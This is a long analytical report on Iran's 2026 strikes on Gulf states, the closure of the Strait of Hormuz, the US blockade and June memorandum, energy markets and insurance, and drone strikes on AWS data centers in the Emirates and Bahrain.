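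More than 70 percent of the attacks caused damage, but this figure doesn't measure the share of missiles and drones that got through. ACLED (2026) includes intercepted strikes and counts several strikes on one place in one day as a single event, according to the notes to its map of the war. If Iran sends 30 drones at a refinery and one starts a fire, ACLED records one damaging attack. By April 9 the Emirates said it had shot down 2,256 drones and 537 ballistic missiles, many times the 49 events in the table. It is also hard to tell where an intercepted drone was heading, so some failed attacks on infrastructure are probably among the attacks with unspecified targets, which would make the recorded success rate too high.

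The damage rate still differed widely between countries. In Kuwait, 38 of 43 recorded attacks did damage, compared with 8 of 27 in Saudi Arabia. Saudi oil matters more to the world economy, but Saudi defenses stopped two-thirds of the attacks. Saudi sites were valuable but well defended (high V and high d), while Kuwaiti sites were less valuable and much easier to hit. Iran attacked both, as expected of a state with thousands of drones.

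According to ACLED, about 19 percent of Iran's attacks in the Gulf states were on infrastructure, both before the ceasefire and after June 17. ACLED takes this as a sign that Iran considers such attacks an effective way to pressure the United States when fighting intensifies. But infrastructure attacks fell from almost four a day in the first 40 days of the war to fewer than one every two days after June 17. A constant share of a much smaller total could also mean that Iran kept the same mix of targets, whether or not it thought the mix was working.

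### Abqaiq and the shortage of interceptors

ACLED records one attack on Saudi infrastructure after June 17, presumably the July 27 strike on Abqaiq, the oil plant that drones and missiles had crippled in 2019. Satellite images showed smoke at the site. That same day, Gulf News' *Three-day lull in fighting boosts hopes for US-Iran breakthrough* (2026) reported that the United States and Iran had not exchanged attacks for three days. Iran may have wanted to remind Saudi Arabia and Washington how much damage a return to fighting could do. One of the Iraqi groups may instead have carried out the strike at a time of its own choosing.

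Such sites get harder to defend as a war goes on, because shooting down each missile uses up at least one interceptor. If Emirati crews fired two interceptors at each of the 537 ballistic missiles they stopped by April 9, they used 1,074 in less than six weeks. ACLED says that falling stockpiles have made Iranian strikes more likely to succeed. A target that was too well defended to be worth attacking in March could therefore have become worth attacking in July, even if its defenders had not moved any batteries. ACLED does not break down the damage by month, so its figures cannot show how large this effect has been.

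The United States has also reportedly let some projectiles pass when they were not heading for American forces. That saves interceptors for the bases but lets the host country be hit. Partner states host American forces partly in the expectation of protection, yet their own refineries come second when interceptors run short. ACLED links the Gulf states' growing interest in diplomacy with Iran to frustration over weakening American security guarantees.

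Iran has also tried to weaken the defenses directly. Its army said that the drones it sent to Kuwait on November 18 targeted Patriot air-defense systems, according to Al-Monitor's *Gulf nations attacked after US strikes Iranian island* (2026). Destroying a battery would lower d for every site it covers.

### A threat to the Gulf's power and water

Kuwait's Shuaiba power and desalination plant came under attack several times during the war. Much of the Gulf depends on desalination for its drinking water, so a sustained campaign against such plants could do far more harm than the loss of a refinery. Iran has mostly used the prospect of such a campaign as a threat.

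In mid-July Trump said he would destroy an Iranian bridge or power plant for every attack on a ship in the strait, and Iran promised "an eye for an eye." *Iran Threatened To 'Black Out' West Asia* (Pandey, 2026) cites two officials who said that, around the end of the month, Iran warned Gulf governments it would black out the region "country by country" if the United States attacked Iran's power plants. The officials said Iran also supplied a long list of targets.

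Trump was then considering what he called the biggest attack since the Second World War. He called it off, citing hopes for the talks and requests from Saudi Arabia, the Emirates and Qatar, which all had much to lose from an exchange of strikes on power plants. This is the clearest case in the war of partner states passing pressure on to the attacker. It does not prove that Iran's threat worked, since Trump had also called off an attack in May, when he said he wanted to give diplomacy more time.

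The threat had an advantage over actual strikes, because the Gulf states had more reason to plead for restraint while the plants were running than they would have had once the plants were in ruins. In that respect it resembled the hostage-taking on Epstein's list of aims. The earlier attacks on Shuaiba made the threat believable but left most of what Iran was threatening intact. However, Iran was trying to prevent only one kind of escalation, and the blockade and the smaller American strikes continued.

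### Why Iran stopped attacking Emirati infrastructure

The Emirates suffered more attacks on infrastructure than any other Gulf state before the April ceasefire, but none from June 18 to July 30, when Kuwait and Bahrain suffered 17 of the 18 attacks. ACLED attributes the shift to politics. Kuwait and Bahrain remained hostile to Iran, while the Emirates restored flights and trade with Iran after the ceasefire began and kept its ties to the United States and Israel. Qatar and Oman, which also were not attacked in that period, were mediating.

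The Emirates received 47 of the first 150 attacks, or 31 percent, but none of the later 18. If each later attack had still had a 31 percent chance of falling there, the probability of none doing so would have been about one in 900. Attacks come in clusters, so the true probability is higher, but Iran's choice of countries had almost certainly changed.

It is harder to say that Emirati diplomacy caused the change. Kuwait and Bahrain host major American bases and support American operations, so Iran had military reasons to concentrate on them. Both also attacked Iran in early July, but this cannot explain why Iran had singled them out, because it was already attacking them by June 28, when The National published *Bahrain and Kuwait targeted after US bombs Iran* (2026).

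According to a later report in The Wall Street Journal, the Emirati air force had also attacked Iran, secretly bombing an oil refinery on Lavan Island on April 8 as the ceasefire was taking hold. Saudi Arabia reportedly also secretly struck launch sites in Iran. The Emirati attack did not keep the Emirates on Iran's target list, and the country's conduct after the ceasefire seems to have mattered more. The secrecy may have helped, because Iran did not have to respond publicly to an attack that nobody had claimed.

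Better relations protected Emirati territory more than Emirati ships. *Iran's attacks show failure to commit to de-escalation* (Ata, 2026) reports that on July 8 Anwar Gargash, an adviser to the Emirati president, cited attacks on commercial vessels as evidence that Iran was not committed to de-escalation. *Iran attacks Kuwait in widening escalation* (The National, 2026) reports that a November attack in the strait hit a vessel belonging to the Emirati state oil company, leaving one crew member missing and 11 injured. Mediation also gave limited protection. Iran claimed to have hit radars in Oman in July, and *Kuwait, Bahrain, and Qatar come under renewed attacks* (Oman Observer, 2026) lists Qatar among that month's targets.

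In the 1980s, Kuwait responded to Iranian pressure by seeking American protection, but ACLED now expects Saudi Arabia to follow the Emirates in avoiding escalation with Iran. The Emirates has conceded little so far, since it has not broken with Washington, but trade and flights are useful to Iran while it is under blockade. ACLED also warns that the arrangement might not last if Iran's infrastructure comes under heavy attack.

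### The law on striking a host state

Iran says it attacks American bases, not its neighbors. Its foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, repeated this at a conference in Qatar on December 5 but conceded that "sometimes maybe one rocket goes out of hand," according to ABC News' *Iran says war with US remains volatile* (2026). Iran has also said that any country that lets others use its territory to attack Iran is a legitimate target. The Gulf governments answered in March that they were not taking part in the war and had a right to defend themselves.

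Iran's claim has some basis in international law. The UN General Assembly's 1974 definition of aggression covers a state that lets another state use its territory to commit aggression against a third. To rely on this, Iran would have to show that the American attack was aggression and that the particular host state had let its territory be used for it. Hosting a base would not be enough. The force that attacked on February 28 reportedly included truck-mounted rocket launchers with a range of a few hundred kilometers, so at least one neighboring state had probably let them fire from its soil. But in the case over American attacks on Iran's oil platforms, the International Court of Justice expected the state claiming self-defense to prove who was responsible for the attack it was answering. Iran would not meet that standard by showing that some unidentified neighbor had probably allowed the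 launches.

Separate rules govern what a state may hit once it is fighting. An air base from which American jets are bombing Iran is a military target. A civilian site becomes one only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it brings a definite military advantage. Some refineries may qualify because they supply fuel to armed forces, but economic pressure on a government does not count as a military advantage. Drinking-water installations have special protection. A stray rocket cannot account for repeated hits on the same refineries, airports and desalination plant.

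The attacks by Kuwait and Bahrain in July strengthened one part of Iran's case, because Iran could cite them without having to prove what the Americans had done from the two states' territory. Kuwait and Bahrain could reply that they were defending themselves against a state that had been striking them since February, but neither argument makes a desalination plant a lawful target.

On March 11, the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 2817, which condemned Iran's strikes on the Gulf states and Jordan as a breach of international law, deplored the attacks on civilian sites and demanded that Iran stop at once (Security Council Report, *S/RES/2817*, 2026). Thirteen members voted for it, and China and Russia abstained. Middle East Eye (2026) reported that 135 countries had sponsored the text, which did not mention the American and Israeli attacks on Iran. Iran's ambassador called the resolution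 a "blatant misuse" of the Council. A Russian draft asking all sides to de-escalate failed.

The omission left open whether Iran was the victim of aggression, and its argument about host states depends on that being true. The resolution did little to restrain Iran, which kept up its attacks for four more weeks, until the ceasefire. But it showed that few governments were willing to treat the strikes on the Gulf as a justified response to the American strikes.

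### Whether widening the war favored Iran

Little more than a week into the war, Pape argued that Iran had shown it could still fight after losing its leaders, and that it had brought many more governments into a conflict the United States could not fully control. Airports closed, foreign workers died and Gulf rulers had to reassure investors. Pape expected these effects to grow with time, because a long war would strain relations between Gulf rulers and their publics, between Washington and Europe, and within Trump's coalition. He argued that Iran did not need to win battles if it could outlast its opponents' political support.

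Pape ascribed four aims to Iran: to destroy the Gulf's reputation for safety, to make hosting American forces more damaging for the host states, to divide Gulf rulers from their publics by presenting itself as resisting American and Israeli dominance, and to exploit chokepoints such as the Strait of Hormuz. He thought Trump had to choose between accepting a limited political loss early and risking a larger one later.

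The two precedents he offers support only part of this. North Vietnamese and Vietcong forces launched an offensive in January 1968, after almost three years of American bombing. They suffered heavy losses, but President Lyndon Johnson soon announced that he would not run again. Communist forces took seven more years to win, and they won with an army on the ground in South Vietnam. Iran has no comparable army in the Gulf states.

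In 1999 NATO planned a three-day air campaign against Serbia, which responded by sending 30,000 troops into Kosovo and driving out more than a million people. The refugee crisis strained the alliance, but NATO kept bombing and prepared a ground invasion, and Serbia gave in after 78 days. Pape rightly presents the case as evidence that air power did not bring a quick victory. But Serbia lost control of Kosovo, so its response is an odd model for a state hoping to end a war better off. The expulsions also took place where Serbia was already fighting, so they widened the conflict mainly by pushing refugees into other countries.

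Some of what Pape predicted for the American side has happened. *Iran attacks US bases in Gulf countries despite diplomatic efforts* (Alashray, 2026) reports that the war raised global energy prices and added to the voter anger that hurt Trump's party in the November elections. Takeyh also sees Iran's attacks in the Gulf and on shipping as its indispensable source of leverage, because they impose costs on the world economy and on American taxpayers. He argues that a government fighting for survival will accept more pain than one fighting a war of choice.

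It is less clear how much the strikes on Gulf states contributed. By Pape's account, polls suggested that most Americans opposed the war after its first week, before a long regional crisis could have changed their minds. Closing the strait probably raised energy prices more than the damage to refineries did. Iran might have had much of the same effect on American voters by disrupting shipping without striking Kuwait's power plants or Dubai's airport.

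The strongest objection came early in the war from ACLED's chief executive, Clionadh Raleigh. She called the attacks a "calculated gamble" that was rapidly damaging Iran's relations with neighbors that had favored diplomacy. She expected them to push countries like Saudi Arabia and the Emirates closer to the American and Israeli campaign, or even into direct military action. By the end of July, four Gulf states that had not joined the original American and Israeli attack had reportedly attacked Iran in retaliation for its strikes.

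Yet Raleigh's prediction, like Pape's, was only partly right. The Emirates attacked Iran and then improved relations with it, and the three governments that pleaded with Trump in August wanted less bombing. The strikes seem to have made Gulf states both more hostile to Iran and more afraid of a wider war. The stronger reaction varied by country, and neither did much to remove American forces. Kuwait and Bahrain still host American bases, and by November Trump was sending a third aircraft carrier and thousands more troops to the region.

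Events in the fall also cast doubt on the idea that time is on Iran's side. The New Indian Express' *Iran widens Gulf attacks, targeting US air base in Kuwait* (2026) reports that Iran's economy was suffering under the blockade while American escorts helped restore oil shipments. Experts it cites thought Iran was growing tired of the status quo. Danny Citrinowicz, a former Iran specialist in Israeli military intelligence whom Altman quotes, saw the November attacks as deliberate, calibrated escalation meant to make the blockade harder to maintain. If Iran had expected to gain by waiting, it would have had less reason to break a two-month lull.

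After the exchange over Qeshm Island, Bahrain intercepted more attacks on November 22, while Iran prepared to send 14 tankers through the blockade, according to Borbon, Pavithran and colleagues (2026), in *Middle East conflict*. At the December conference, Qatar's prime minister said that mediation sometimes reached a stalemate. Araghchi said that Iran's offer, based on the June memorandum, still stood. He admitted that American sanctions had been harmful and costly but said that Iran would bear them for "as long as it takes." Pape's argument depends on that claim being true, though Iran's government would have reason to make it whether or not it was true.

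## The closing of the Strait of Hormuz in 2026

Iran's missiles and drones could do damage only in its own region, but closing the Strait of Hormuz raised fuel prices around the world. Before the war, the strait carried about 15 million barrels a day of crude oil and 5 million of refined products, roughly a fifth of the world's supply, according to Brookings' *From chokepoint to crisis* (2026). Iran had threatened for decades to close the strait. It largely did so in March 2026, and nine months later the strait was still only partly open.

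### Why Iran had only made threats

In December 2011 an Iranian vice president warned that not a drop of oil would pass through the strait if Western governments imposed sanctions on Iranian oil. They imposed them the next year, but Iran left the strait open. In June 2025, after the American strikes on Iran's nuclear sites, its parliament endorsed closing the strait, but the government did not do so.

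Iran had a lot to lose. Almost all its oil exports used the strait, and most of them went to China, which also bought heavily from the Arab side of the Gulf. A closure would have cut off Iran's oil income and angered its main customer. It would also have given the US Navy a reason to destroy Iran's boats and coastal missiles, with the support of most oil importers.

The United States attacked anyway on February 28, so Iran no longer had to worry about provoking an attack. Iran also found that it could close the strait to others and still use it. For the first six weeks of the war, it kept exporting about 2 million barrels of crude a day while hardly any other country's tankers dared to sail.

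### How a few attacks stopped the traffic

By March 1, the second day of the war, at least 150 ships had anchored in and around the strait, according to Reuters' *Marine insurers cancel war risk cover, tanker costs to rise*. Several large marine insurers gave notice that day that they would cancel war-risk cover from March 5. By March 2, most underwriters were offering no cover for the strait, and rates elsewhere in the Gulf had risen from 0.2 percent of a ship's value to as much as 1 percent, as Saul and Jones reported in *Mideast Gulf ship insurance costs soar* (2026). Only four vessels went through the strait on March 8, according to S&P Global, compared with about 125 large commercial ships a day before the war, according to The Jerusalem Post's *How the Iran war could affect oil prices*.

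Iran used drones, ballistic missiles and small boats, but Brookings concludes that threats and a few attacks were enough to block the strait. Part of the reason is that each ship that stays away makes the crossing more dangerous for the rest. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Iran hits one ship a day. If 125 ships cross, each faces a 0.8 percent risk. If only 25 cross, the risk rises to 4 percent, and if only ten cross, it rises to 10 percent, even though Iran hits no more ships than before. This also makes it hard to restart traffic, because the crossing would be fairly safe if every ship returned together, but nobody wants to go first.

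It matters whether shipowners stayed away for lack of insurance or out of fear, because a government can replace an insurance policy more easily than it can reassure a crew. CIMSEC's *The Insurance Chokepoint*, from a forum on maritime security, treats war-risk pricing as a means of coercion. But the Lloyd's Market Association, the trade body for London's insurers, said that cover was available and that safety concerns were keeping ships away, according to Daily Sabah's *Ship insurers weigh war risks for critical but perilous Gulf route*.

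Insurers had a reputation to protect when they said that insurance was not what kept ships away, but prices mostly support them. By mid-March cover cost about 5 percent of a ship's value, or $5 million for a $100 million tanker, according to Insurance Journal's *Shipping Insurance Costs to Cross Hormuz Soar After Vessel Attacks* (2026). As in the 1980s, this was small compared with the value of the cargo. For a ship carrying 2 million barrels, it added $2.50 a barrel, or $5 at a 10 percent premium, while the price of oil rose by more than $40 a barrel at its peak. Brokers told S&P Global that an insured tanker could earn a record freight rate, but owners still held back because of the risk to crews.

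Insurance was a bigger obstacle for smaller ships. At a premium of 10 percent of the ship's value, insuring a $50 million tanker carrying 300,000 barrels of gasoline would cost almost $17 a barrel. This fits the shipbroker BRS's view, cited in S&P Global's *Hormuz insurance costs deter clean tankers more than crude carriers* (2026), that high premiums deterred tankers carrying refined products more than those carrying crude.

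Iran also said that it had mined the two shipping lanes in the middle of the strait. Such a claim can keep ships away almost as well as real mines, at least until someone searches the lanes. Iran encouraged ships to use a route through its own waters, where the Revolutionary Guards charged a toll. The toll was $1 a barrel, or $2 million for a very large tanker, according to some reports. That was less than half the cost of insurance in March, and the ships that paid made up most of the little remaining traffic.

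### Volumes, prices and premiums

| | Before the war | Worst point | After the June memorandum | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ships a day through the strait | About 125 | 4 on March 8 | Slowly rising on June 22 | Uncertain, as many sail untracked |
| Oil through the strait, barrels a day | 20.1 million | About 3 million in March | No comparable figure | About 8.7 million in November, crude only |
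| Brent crude, per barrel | $70–73 | $115 | Below $109 until mid-September | $93 on December 3 |
| War-risk premium, share of ship's value | 0.25% | About 10% | Below 2% | 6–9% in late September |

The March volume is an estimate. *Hormuz Oil Flows Fell Nearly 30% Last Quarter* (2026) reports the US Energy Information Administration's average of 14.6 million barrels a day for the first three months of the year. That average understates the collapse in March because January and February were normal months. If oil flowed in those two months at the previous quarter's rate of 20.7 million barrels a day, March averaged only about 3 million, a drop of roughly 85 percent. Iran's own crude would account for two-thirds of the remaining flow.

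Stored oil made up for some of the lost supply at first. Commercial stocks were high because oil had been in surplus before the war, and members of the International Energy Agency (IEA) agreed to sell 400 million barrels from their reserves, the largest release ever. The release added 2.5 to 3 million barrels a day, about a fifth of the more than 14 million barrels a day of production lost in the affected countries. Brookings expected it to run out by July or August.

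Natural gas and refined products were harder to replace. About a fifth of the world's liquefied natural gas had passed through the strait, mostly from Qatar, which had also shut its main plant. EPRINC, an energy research foundation, notes that neither gas nor refined products have a bypass comparable to the crude pipelines. By mid-June, Middle Eastern exports of refined products had fallen to 1 million barrels a day, compared with the 5.9 million that the strait alone had carried in 2025.

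### The American blockade

On April 13 the United States began to blockade Iran's ports. Like the closure, this counter-retaliation put pressure on a government by stopping its trade, and it also hurt buyers who had no part in the war. It ended the arrangement that had let Iran keep the strait closed at little loss to itself.

The blockade worked slowly because Iran had prepared for it or was lucky. When the war started, Iran had 136 million barrels of oil stored outside the region, mostly on tankers off Malaysia and Singapore, according to the Associated Press report *Oil is still flowing from the Mideast but the situation is fragile* (Naharnet, 2026). This was enough for 68 days of sales at 2 million barrels a day, and by December it was all gone. China pays for its oil with a delay, so Iran's oil revenue could fall to zero by the middle of the month. At $95 a barrel, the lost exports would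 be worth up to $190 million a day.

By December 3 American forces had redirected 163 ships, according to CBS News. President Trump called the blockade "the best Blockade in Naval history" and said he could end the war quickly but did not need to use major force.

### What Iran obtained in the June memorandum

By June the United States and Iran were each holding up the other's trade, and in the memorandum of understanding they signed on June 17, they agreed to release it in exchange. According to the text in Axios' *READ* (2026), which a reporter transcribed as an American official read it aloud, the United States would begin lifting the blockade at once and finish within 30 days. Iranian shipping would recover in proportion to the traffic that Iran let back through the strait. This resembles Iran's earlier exchanges of captured tankers, except that the two sides released trade gradually,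 so neither had to make its full concession first.

Iran's other gains were mostly promises about a final deal, which negotiators had 60 days to reach.

| What Iran wanted | What the memorandum offered | Position in early December |
|---|---|---|
| Control of the strait | Free passage for 60 days, with talks between Iran and Oman on how to run it afterward | Iran claims control, while American forces guard a lane near Oman |
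| End of the blockade | Complete removal within 30 days | Blockade in force |
| End of sanctions | Waivers for oil sales at once, full removal as part of a final deal | Still one of Iran's conditions for peace |
| Compensation | A plan for at least $300 billion in reconstruction and development | No final deal |
| American withdrawal | Forces to leave Iran's vicinity within 30 days of a final deal | More American forces on the way |

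Iran also stood to regain its frozen funds. In return, it reopened the strait, repeated that it would not build nuclear weapons and agreed to leave its nuclear program unchanged during the talks. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) judged that much of the agreement restored the prewar situation, but that Iran got several benefits up front while giving little. The American concessions on oil sales and sanctions went beyond those in the 2015 nuclear agreement.

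On paper, this was far more than Iran had won from the United States by attacking the Saudi oil plants in 2019 or seizing tankers. The closure was probably the main reason, since reopening the strait was the main thing Iran had to offer. The 60-day limit on free passage also left room for Iran to charge tolls later. Brookings had warned that such tolls could encourage other countries to charge them at chokepoints such as the Strait of Malacca.

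Neither leader was committed to the deal. Trump said the United States would go back to "dropping bombs" if he didn't like it. Iran's new supreme leader, Mojtaba Khamenei, said he had approved the deal despite having "another view in principle," according to Iran International's *Khamenei shifts responsibility for MoU as Iran, US implement Hormuz terms* (2026).

Both sides began carrying out the terms on June 18. Oil and gas tankers were sailing four days later, as Tan, Chow and Saul reported in *Tanker Traffic Through Hormuz Picks Up After Slower Flows* (2026). War-risk premiums fell gradually from a peak of 10 percent to below 2 percent. By July 9, as the United States and Iran exchanged attacks again, premiums were back at 2 to 6 percent, according to Bloomberg's *Hormuz War-Risk Cover Climbs as Shipowners Pull Back* (2026). Either government could withdraw its concessions under the memorandum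 within days, whereas the return of a tanker is permanent.

### Pipelines and the Red Sea

Only Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates have pipelines that can carry large amounts of oil around the strait. Saudi Arabia's East-West pipeline runs to Yanbu, a port on the Red Sea, and by June it was carrying 7 million barrels a day, its full capacity. The Emirates' line to Fujairah, on the Gulf of Oman, carried another 1.8 million. Kuwait, Qatar and Bahrain have almost no way around the strait.

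These figures overstate the relief, because both lines were already in use before the war and some of the oil in the Saudi line stays in the country. The American Petroleum Institute, an industry group, estimated that tanker loadings at Yanbu and Fujairah had more than doubled to about 5.8 million barrels a day (API's *Alternative routes have helped keep some Middle East crude oil exports moving*). That is an increase of about 3 million barrels a day, roughly a fifth of the crude that used to go through the strait.

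The pipelines became more attractive targets as they carried more oil. On September 11, Saudi Arabia shut the East-West line after drone attacks that it said came from Iraq, where Iran backs several militias. Tankers stopped loading at Yanbu. Brent rose above $109 a barrel on September 15 and was on course for its highest close in nearly four months. Two weeks after the shutdown, oil was flowing through the pipeline again in smaller amounts, but tankers had not resumed loading, according to *Saudi Oil Export Strategy Hits New Hurdle* (Saul, 2026).

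Tankers from Yanbu also faced danger farther south, because the shortest route to Asia passes through Bab el-Mandab, the narrow strait between Yemen and the Horn of Africa. On July 20 the Houthis declared an embargo on Saudi shipping, according to S&P Global, and in September they captured an island in the middle of the strait. They promised to attack only ships linked to Saudi Arabia, and insurance prices suggest insurers believed them. By late September, insuring a Saudi-linked tanker cost about 3 percent of the ship's value if it called at Yanbu and up to 7 percent if it called at a Saudi port near Yemen. The rate for other tankers in the Red Sea was typically 0.2 to 0.3 percent.

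The Houthis chose ships according to their business ties, and so largely avoided the harm to neutral countries that closing a strait usually causes. The chief executive of one shipping company told Saul that the Strait of Hormuz had become the easier route, because American forces offered some protection there and nobody did in the Red Sea.

Gulf governments plan to build more pipelines. An analyst at the research firm Rystad Energy expects them to spend $20 billion to $30 billion over the next four or five years. *The Postwar Threat to Gulf Energy Infrastructure* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that new lines will weaken Iran's hold over exports but remain vulnerable to drones, missiles and sabotage. CSIS is most concerned about processing plants, storage sites and pipelines, because damage to one can disrupt a whole system, as it did at Abqaiq in 2019.

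CSIS doubts that any affordable defense could fully protect such long networks. It recommends investing as much in spare capacity, duplicate routes and fast repairs as in defense. In the rule for choosing a target, these measures lower V, the harm from a successful strike, and leave d unchanged. Unlike an air-defense battery, a stock of spare pumps can help at any site that uses them.

### The guarded lane and the mines of December

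American forces now protect a shipping lane close to the coast of Oman. Tankers cross at night with their tracking systems and phones off, transfer their oil to other ships waiting in the Gulf of Oman, and go back for more. One captain saw an explosion ahead and had to steer a 300-meter ship around the vessel in front (Longley, *No Lights, No Radio*, 2026).

Gulf crude exports by all routes almost completely recovered in October, then fell in November to about 13 million barrels a day, roughly 80 percent of the prewar level. About two-thirds of that, or 8.7 million barrels a day, went through the strait, compared with 14.2 million in 2025. The US military says it has guided more than 4,000 ships carrying 2 billion barrels of crude out of the Gulf in recent months. At November's rate, that much oil would take more than seven months to pass through the strait, so the military may be defining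 "guided" broadly.

Iran responded by attacking more ships. Lloyd's List Intelligence, a shipping data company, confirmed 37 attacks in October, the most in any month of the war, and another researcher counted at least 33 ships hit in November. By early December, 26 seafarers had died since the war began. Iran is also compiling a blacklist of ships that use the American lane and has added 26 tugboats to it. At least two tugs have come under attack. If tugs stay away, a crew could lose its ship to a fire it might have survived with their help, so Iran can make each hit more frightening without hitting more tankers.

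In the first days of December, Iran's Revolutionary Guards said that three tankers had hit mines, and then that two more had done so on the night of December 1, according to MarineLink's *Two Oil Tankers Hit Sea Mines in Hormuz, Iran Says* (2026). They reported another on December 3, and the next day said that three had exploded and caught fire since Thursday night (Reuters' *Iran's Revolutionary Guards Say Three Oil Tankers Hit Naval Mines* (2026)). The announcements cover up to nine tankers, but some may overlap.

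It is not clear that mines caused the damage. CBS News reports that the United States still describes the strait as free of mines, and that independent monitors have had trouble verifying Iran's claims. Some crews have reported explosions without knowing whether a mine or a missile caused them. But Iran seems to be trying to lay mines, since American forces destroyed mine-laying sea drones on November 29 and December 3.

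Iran has a reason to blame mines for the damage. Its navy said that one of the burning tankers had entered a prohibited area with its navigation systems off, according to Reuters' *Iran says tanker catches fire after hitting sea mine* (2026). This account presents the damage as the captain's fault and makes a reprisal harder to justify. Similar doubts about responsibility helped Iran escape a reprisal over the *Bridgeton* in 1987.

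Oil traders were only mildly alarmed. Brent jumped by more than $4 on December 1 and reached $95.50 the next day (Pan, *Oil extends rally as attacks on Gulf shipping mount*, 2026). It fell by about 2 percent on December 3, as traders gave more weight to rising supplies elsewhere (Ship & Bunker, *Investors Break Oil Gains Pattern As Glut Signs Persist*, 2026).

### How long experts had expected a closure to last

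The best-known prewar study of whether Iran could close the strait was *Closing Time* (2008), by the political scientist Caitlin Talmadge. She estimated that Iran could stop or impede traffic for a month or more if it combined its mines, anti-ship missiles and air defenses well. She warned that reopening the strait would probably lead to a large air and naval campaign. American commanders sounded more confident. In 2012 General Martin Dempsey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that Iran could block the strait for a time but the United States could reopen it.

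The near-total closure lasted about three and a half months and ended with an agreement rather than a military victory. Serious disruption returned in July. Talmadge's estimate of "a month or more" was therefore correct but far too short for planning, though it was closer than the predictions of those who expected the navy to reopen the strait quickly. Mine clearance was a smaller part of the problem than she suggested. Iran could fire drones and missiles from almost anywhere along its coast, and Brookings argues that restoring free navigation by force would require controlling that territory.

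Forecasts of the economic damage were often too gloomy. Brent's wartime peak of $115 was about 60 percent above its prewar price, and by late November the IEA expected the oil market to be in surplus for the quarter. That surplus arose partly because people could no longer afford as much fuel.

### Who paid, and how much leverage was left

Asian countries suffered early and heavily because they are close to the Gulf and depend on its oil. In June the US Energy Information Administration forecast that world oil demand would fall by 1.1 million barrels a day in 2026 because of high prices, fuel shortages and government conservation measures, particularly in Asia (gCaptain, 2026). China, which had been Iran's best customer and had no part in the attack on it, cut its crude imports and refinery output.

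Asia's costs also rose because freight to its ports climbed to as much as $37 a barrel, more than five times the prewar rate. If buyers paid the whole increase, it would have added about $30 to the cost of a barrel, more than the $22 rise in Brent that remained in early December. Gulf producers probably absorbed some of it by accepting lower prices.

Americans also paid more for fuel, although the United States produces more oil than any other country. Gasoline peaked in mid-May at about $1.50 a gallon above its prewar price. By the Energy Information Administration's rule of thumb, each extra dollar on a barrel of crude adds 2.4 cents to a gallon of gasoline, so even Brent at $115 would have raised the price by only about $1.04. The shortage of refined fuel probably explains the rest. Trump signed the memorandum a month after the peak, which suggests that fuel prices influenced him, though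 he had other reasons to want the war over.

The same rule implies that crude prices were adding only about 52 cents a gallon in early December. Iran's leverage over Washington had therefore shrunk while the blockade was depleting its income, but Iran had not reduced its demands. A foreign ministry spokesman said in November that Iran wanted an end to sanctions and the blockade, along with everything else in the memorandum, according to ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026). On December 4 Iran's top security official called its seven conditions for reopening the strait non-negotiable.

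Hamidreza Azizi, an Iran analyst at the International Crisis Group, told the Associated Press that Iran was attacking individual tankers to raise the pressure while avoiding strikes on energy plants, which could start a much wider war. Washington seemed to believe the blockade would eventually force concessions, but Azizi thought Iran might risk a larger escalation now instead of waiting until its position got even weaker.

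## Strikes on data centers and threats to undersea cables in the Gulf

One of the larger escalations Iran has openly threatened is an attack on American technology companies' data centers in the Gulf. On March 1, the second day of the war, Iranian drones hit two data centers in the United Arab Emirates run by Amazon Web Services (AWS), the Amazon division that rents computing power and storage to other businesses. A third AWS site, in Bahrain, was also damaged. Tom's Hardware reports in *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* that the Uptime Institute, which studies data centers, considers the strikes the first confirmed military attack on a major cloud provider.

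### Why losing two of three sites mattered so much

The drones arrived before sunrise, and AWS first reported problems with power and connectivity. It took nearly 36 hours to confirm that drones were the cause, according to The Stack. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, published by the London defense think tank RUSI, judges it highly likely that Iran aimed at the Emirati data centers, because its other strikes in the Gulf had been fairly precise and a data center is a large target.

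AWS said the strikes damaged the buildings and disrupted their power, and that firefighting caused water damage as well. The Record's *Iranian drone strikes hit Amazon data centers in Gulf, disrupting cloud services* reports that local fire departments also shut off the backup generators while they worked. In Bahrain, a drone struck close to the site, AWS said.

AWS groups its data centers into regions and splits each region into "availability zones", which are separate sites with their own power, cooling and networking, joined by fast connections. Careful customers run their software in at least two zones so that one can take over if the other fails. The drones knocked out two of the Emirati region's three zones.

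Losing two zones is much more than twice as bad as losing one. Suppose each of the three zones normally runs at two-thirds of its capacity. If one fails, the other two can absorb its work by running at full capacity, but if two fail, the last can handle only half the region's work. Many databases also keep a copy of each record in all three zones and accept a change only when at least two copies confirm it. With one copy left, such a database stops accepting changes even though that copy still works.

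The design protects against accidents, which rarely hit two sites at once. If each zone had a 1 percent chance of failing in any month, independently of the others, at least two of the three would fail in the same month about once every 280 years. That estimate doesn't apply to an enemy who can send a drone to each site, because the failures would no longer be independent.

About 60 AWS services were disrupted, including rented servers, file storage and databases. Affected customers included the ride-hailing and delivery company Careem, two payments firms, and major Emirati banks such as Emirates NBD and First Abu Dhabi Bank. AWS advised customers to move their work to other regions.

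### Six months without a full recovery

| Date in 2026 | State of the AWS regions |
|---|---|
| March 1 | Two of three Emirati zones down; one Bahraini zone without power |
| April 30 | 37 services still disrupted in the Emirates; recovery expected to take several months |
| September 15 | Data held only in one Emirati zone beyond recovery; Bahrain region effectively offline |

The April figures come from Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026). By then Amazon had suspended billing in both regions. *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that by September most customers had resumed operations elsewhere, using backups or data they could still copy. Customers whose only copy was in the lost zone could not recover this way.

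Some customers may have had legal reasons not to keep a copy abroad. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* describes a dilemma for companies subject to data residency rules, which require them to store data inside the country. They can comply and risk losing all their data in a missile strike, or keep a backup abroad and risk a heavy fine.

The March 1 strikes probably did not cause all of this damage. Bahrain lost one zone that day, but by September several of its zones had suffered damage. Tom's Hardware reported that after a later missile attack, AWS declared multiple zones in Bahrain and Dubai "hard down." The Times of Israel's *Amazon says Bahrain, UAE cloud regions damaged in Iran war* reported that when Reuters asked in the spring, AWS did not immediately say whether drones had hit its facilities or landed nearby.

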